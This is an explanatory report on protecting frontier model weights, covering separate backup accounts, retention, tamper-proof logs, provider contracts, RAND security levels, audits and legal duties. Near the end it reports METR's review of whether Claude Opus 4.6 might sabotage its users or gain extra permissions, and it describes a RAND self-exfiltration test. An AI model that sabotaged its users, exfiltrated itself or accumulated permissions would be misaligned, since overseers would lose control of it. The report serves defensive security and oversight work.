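If a developer keeps backups and logs in a separate account, an intruder who controls the main account can't delete or rewrite them. Thieves could also steal readable weights from that second account, so the developer should encrypt the backups there with a key that the account can't use.

Keeping backups in a separate account mostly adds administrative work. Staff have to manage another set of permissions, and recovery takes longer because they need access to two places. The separation fails if the same engineers have full control of both accounts. It also fails if both accounts use one login system, because an intruder who takes over that system can reach everything. The developer can test the separation by asking whether any one person could delete the model and all its backups in an afternoon.

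### Short retention

The developer can automatically delete checkpoints, snapshots and prompt logs after a set period unless somebody asks to keep them, which limits how long a forgotten copy can do harm.

Deleting old checkpoints and logs means losing research material and evidence. A researcher may want a checkpoint from last year to find out when a model acquired some behaviour. Deleting security logs early is worse, because the developer may need them to find out when an intrusion happened, as in the 2023 Microsoft email case. Developers can delete prompt logs after days or weeks, but it is reasonable to keep records of who opened the weights for a year or more.

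Automatic deletion can fail without anyone noticing, for example when the rule covers a storage bucket but not the snapshots of a server. It can also erase a checkpoint that somebody needed. A court order may suspend it, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

### Logs that an intruder can't change

Logging can shorten the time before the developer learns of a theft, though it doesn't remove any copies. RAND asks for a record of every sensitive use of the weights from its second security level up, kept in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. At the fourth level, hardware has to enforce this, for instance with a cable that carries data only one way, to a separate network. An intruder on the sending side then has no connection through which to alter old entries.

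The equipment costs far less than the staff needed to read the alerts. A large training cluster produces huge numbers of harmless events, and staff who see a false alarm every hour soon stop checking alerts closely. On a managed service, the developer also depends on what the provider chooses to record, so it should ask for a sample of the logs first.

### Contract terms

A contract is often the only protection for copies in accounts that the provider owns. The most useful terms probably cover which staff may read the data, how quickly the provider must report an intrusion, when it must finish deleting each kind of copy, and whether the developer may inspect the evidence. A deadline for handing over details would have helped OpenAI, which received the affected data 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the intrusion. The contract can also require the provider to tell the developer about government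 demands where the law allows.

Anthropic says vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits, hold recognised certifications and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. These are sensible minimum terms, though the largest clouds already meet the main ones for all their customers. In its public summary, Anthropic doesn't mention a deadline for deletion or a right to inspect.

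A developer that spends billions with a cloud provider can negotiate good contract terms, but a small one has to accept the standard contract. Even a strong contract doesn't help if nobody discovers the breach, and compensation can't undo the theft of weights.

### Restore and deletion tests

Tests come last because they check whether the other remedies work rather than reducing the risk directly. In a restore test, staff restore the model from its backup onto a well-guarded machine and confirm that it matches the original. In a deletion test, they delete a dummy file and try to recover it from every snapshot, backup and region they can reach. After the provider's deletion deadline, they can try again and ask for written confirmation that the remaining copies are gone.

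RAND recommends a third kind of test for its fourth security level. The developer places software in the same environment as the weights, and the software tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. Meanwhile, a team looks for other ways to get data out. If either succeeds, a thief could use the same route.

All of these tests take skilled people away from other work, and a restore test creates another readable copy that someone has to destroy. A deletion test can show that a file survives, but if the developer can't find the file, a copy may still remain inside the provider's systems, where the developer can't see it.

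### What the five security levels require

A developer can check each copy on its list against RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which range from protection against amateur attackers to protection against the most capable states.

| Level | Number and location of copies | Encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in standard clouds; employees may make copies but should keep them on company systems | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis |
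| SL2 | Only on servers; untracked copies may exist, but the same rules apply to every copy | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines not shared with other organisations; no more than 20 people able to make copies | As SL2, with keys on dedicated devices |
| SL4 | Physically separate set-ups, at least in a room of their own; a limit in hardware on outgoing data | Weights decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) |
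| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof hardware | No way to recover a lost key |

An ordinary cloud is good enough for SL1 and SL2, but at SL3 RAND wants weights kept on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS's GovCloud, and says that no third-party service should have access to them. On a strict reading, this rules out a managed service such as Bedrock, where the provider holds and runs the model. A developer could therefore meet SL3 in its own storage and still fall short because a managed service holds another copy of the model.

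At SL4, RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the storage requirements, although a more specialised one might. SL4 also requires that all the connections from a protected site together release no more than about 5 per cent of the model's size in a year, though RAND acknowledges that this threshold needs more research. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 yet. The special hardware for SL5 would hold the weights themselves, not just their keys, and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing such a device eighth in importance.

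RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and offers them as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the top two levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights and whether limits on outgoing data are practical. The broad advice to keep few copies in well-guarded places is therefore better supported than the exact figures.

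### What auditors look for

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security measures for AI. It updated the matrix to version 1.1 on 22 June 2026, with separate instructions for each kind of company. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for developers, meaning the organisations that train models, to have an independent assessment at least once a year, and again after a significant change such as a new model or a security incident. The developer then has to give each problem an owner and a deadline, and check that the fix worked.

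The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives instructions for auditing cloud providers. Some of the evidence auditors collect would help a developer complete its list. They request records of disaster-recovery tests and examine how the provider switches to a spare system and its settings for replicating data. They also check that the provider logs the use of keys and can replace or revoke them.

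However, the auditors examine replication to find out whether customers' systems would survive an outage. Extra replicas help with that, but each one is another copy to protect from theft. A developer that wants to use the auditors' evidence should ask to see the replication settings themselves, since a passing result is weak evidence that the copies are kept secret.

Auditors may also overlook copies of the weights because they divide the work between them. The Cloud Security Alliance wants each company's assessment to focus on the components and data that company is responsible for. The provider is responsible for a copy of the weights on a managed service, so the developer's auditor may never look at it, and the provider's auditor may treat it like any other file. The developer can close this gap by listing these copies in its own audit plan and asking the provider for evidence.

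Audits designed for AI companies are still at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* ranks developing them seventh in importance, but some of its authors work for a company that sells such audits.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

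The Code's commitments on unreleased weights are close to the assessment described here. Signatories undertake to keep a secure register of all the devices and locations where they store a model's parameters, and to set alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They also undertake to encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and to decrypt them only into memory that doesn't persist after the task. A developer can use different measures if they achieve the same aims. A register that omits the provider's copies would hardly cover every location, but the developer may have to rely on the provider to identify those copies.

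California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is less specific. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because developers have to address both groups, it doesn't matter here whether a cloud executive counts as an insider. But the law doesn't limit the number of copies or require a register of them. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to meet the publication requirement.

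SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovers someone has copied its model from a provider's backup may not have to report it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders have little information to make their own assessment. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic names attacks on cloud infrastructure and physical attacks among six kinds of threat to its weights, and it lists the clouds that serve each family of models. But in the appendix on weight security, Anthropic doesn't give the number of copies, mention backups, or say who holds the keys in each cloud or which of its ten notable controls apply inside the partners' services. Readers also can't tell whether the caveats that Anthropic blacked out in the August edition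 concern providers.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of copies would help thieves choose a target. An outside reviewer could instead read the list in confidence, and Anthropic has already allowed a similar confidential review on another subject. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine the people using it. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the risk report, including five passages hidden from the public, and responded to more than two dozen questions.

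Backups and copies held by cloud providers were outside the subject of METR's review. Its closest comment was that Claude could probably find more ways to gain extra permissions than any single employee could. METR called this a minor issue and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report in March. If METR was right, a developer should also check whether its own AI agents can reach each copy on its list.

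The arrangement had limits that would matter in a review of copies. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and METR reworded one passage to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR says the change didn't affect its main conclusions, and it wants developers in future reviews to have only the right to remove sensitive details. A reviewer of provider-held copies would also need the providers' cooperation, since Anthropic can't grant access to Amazon's or Google's internal records.
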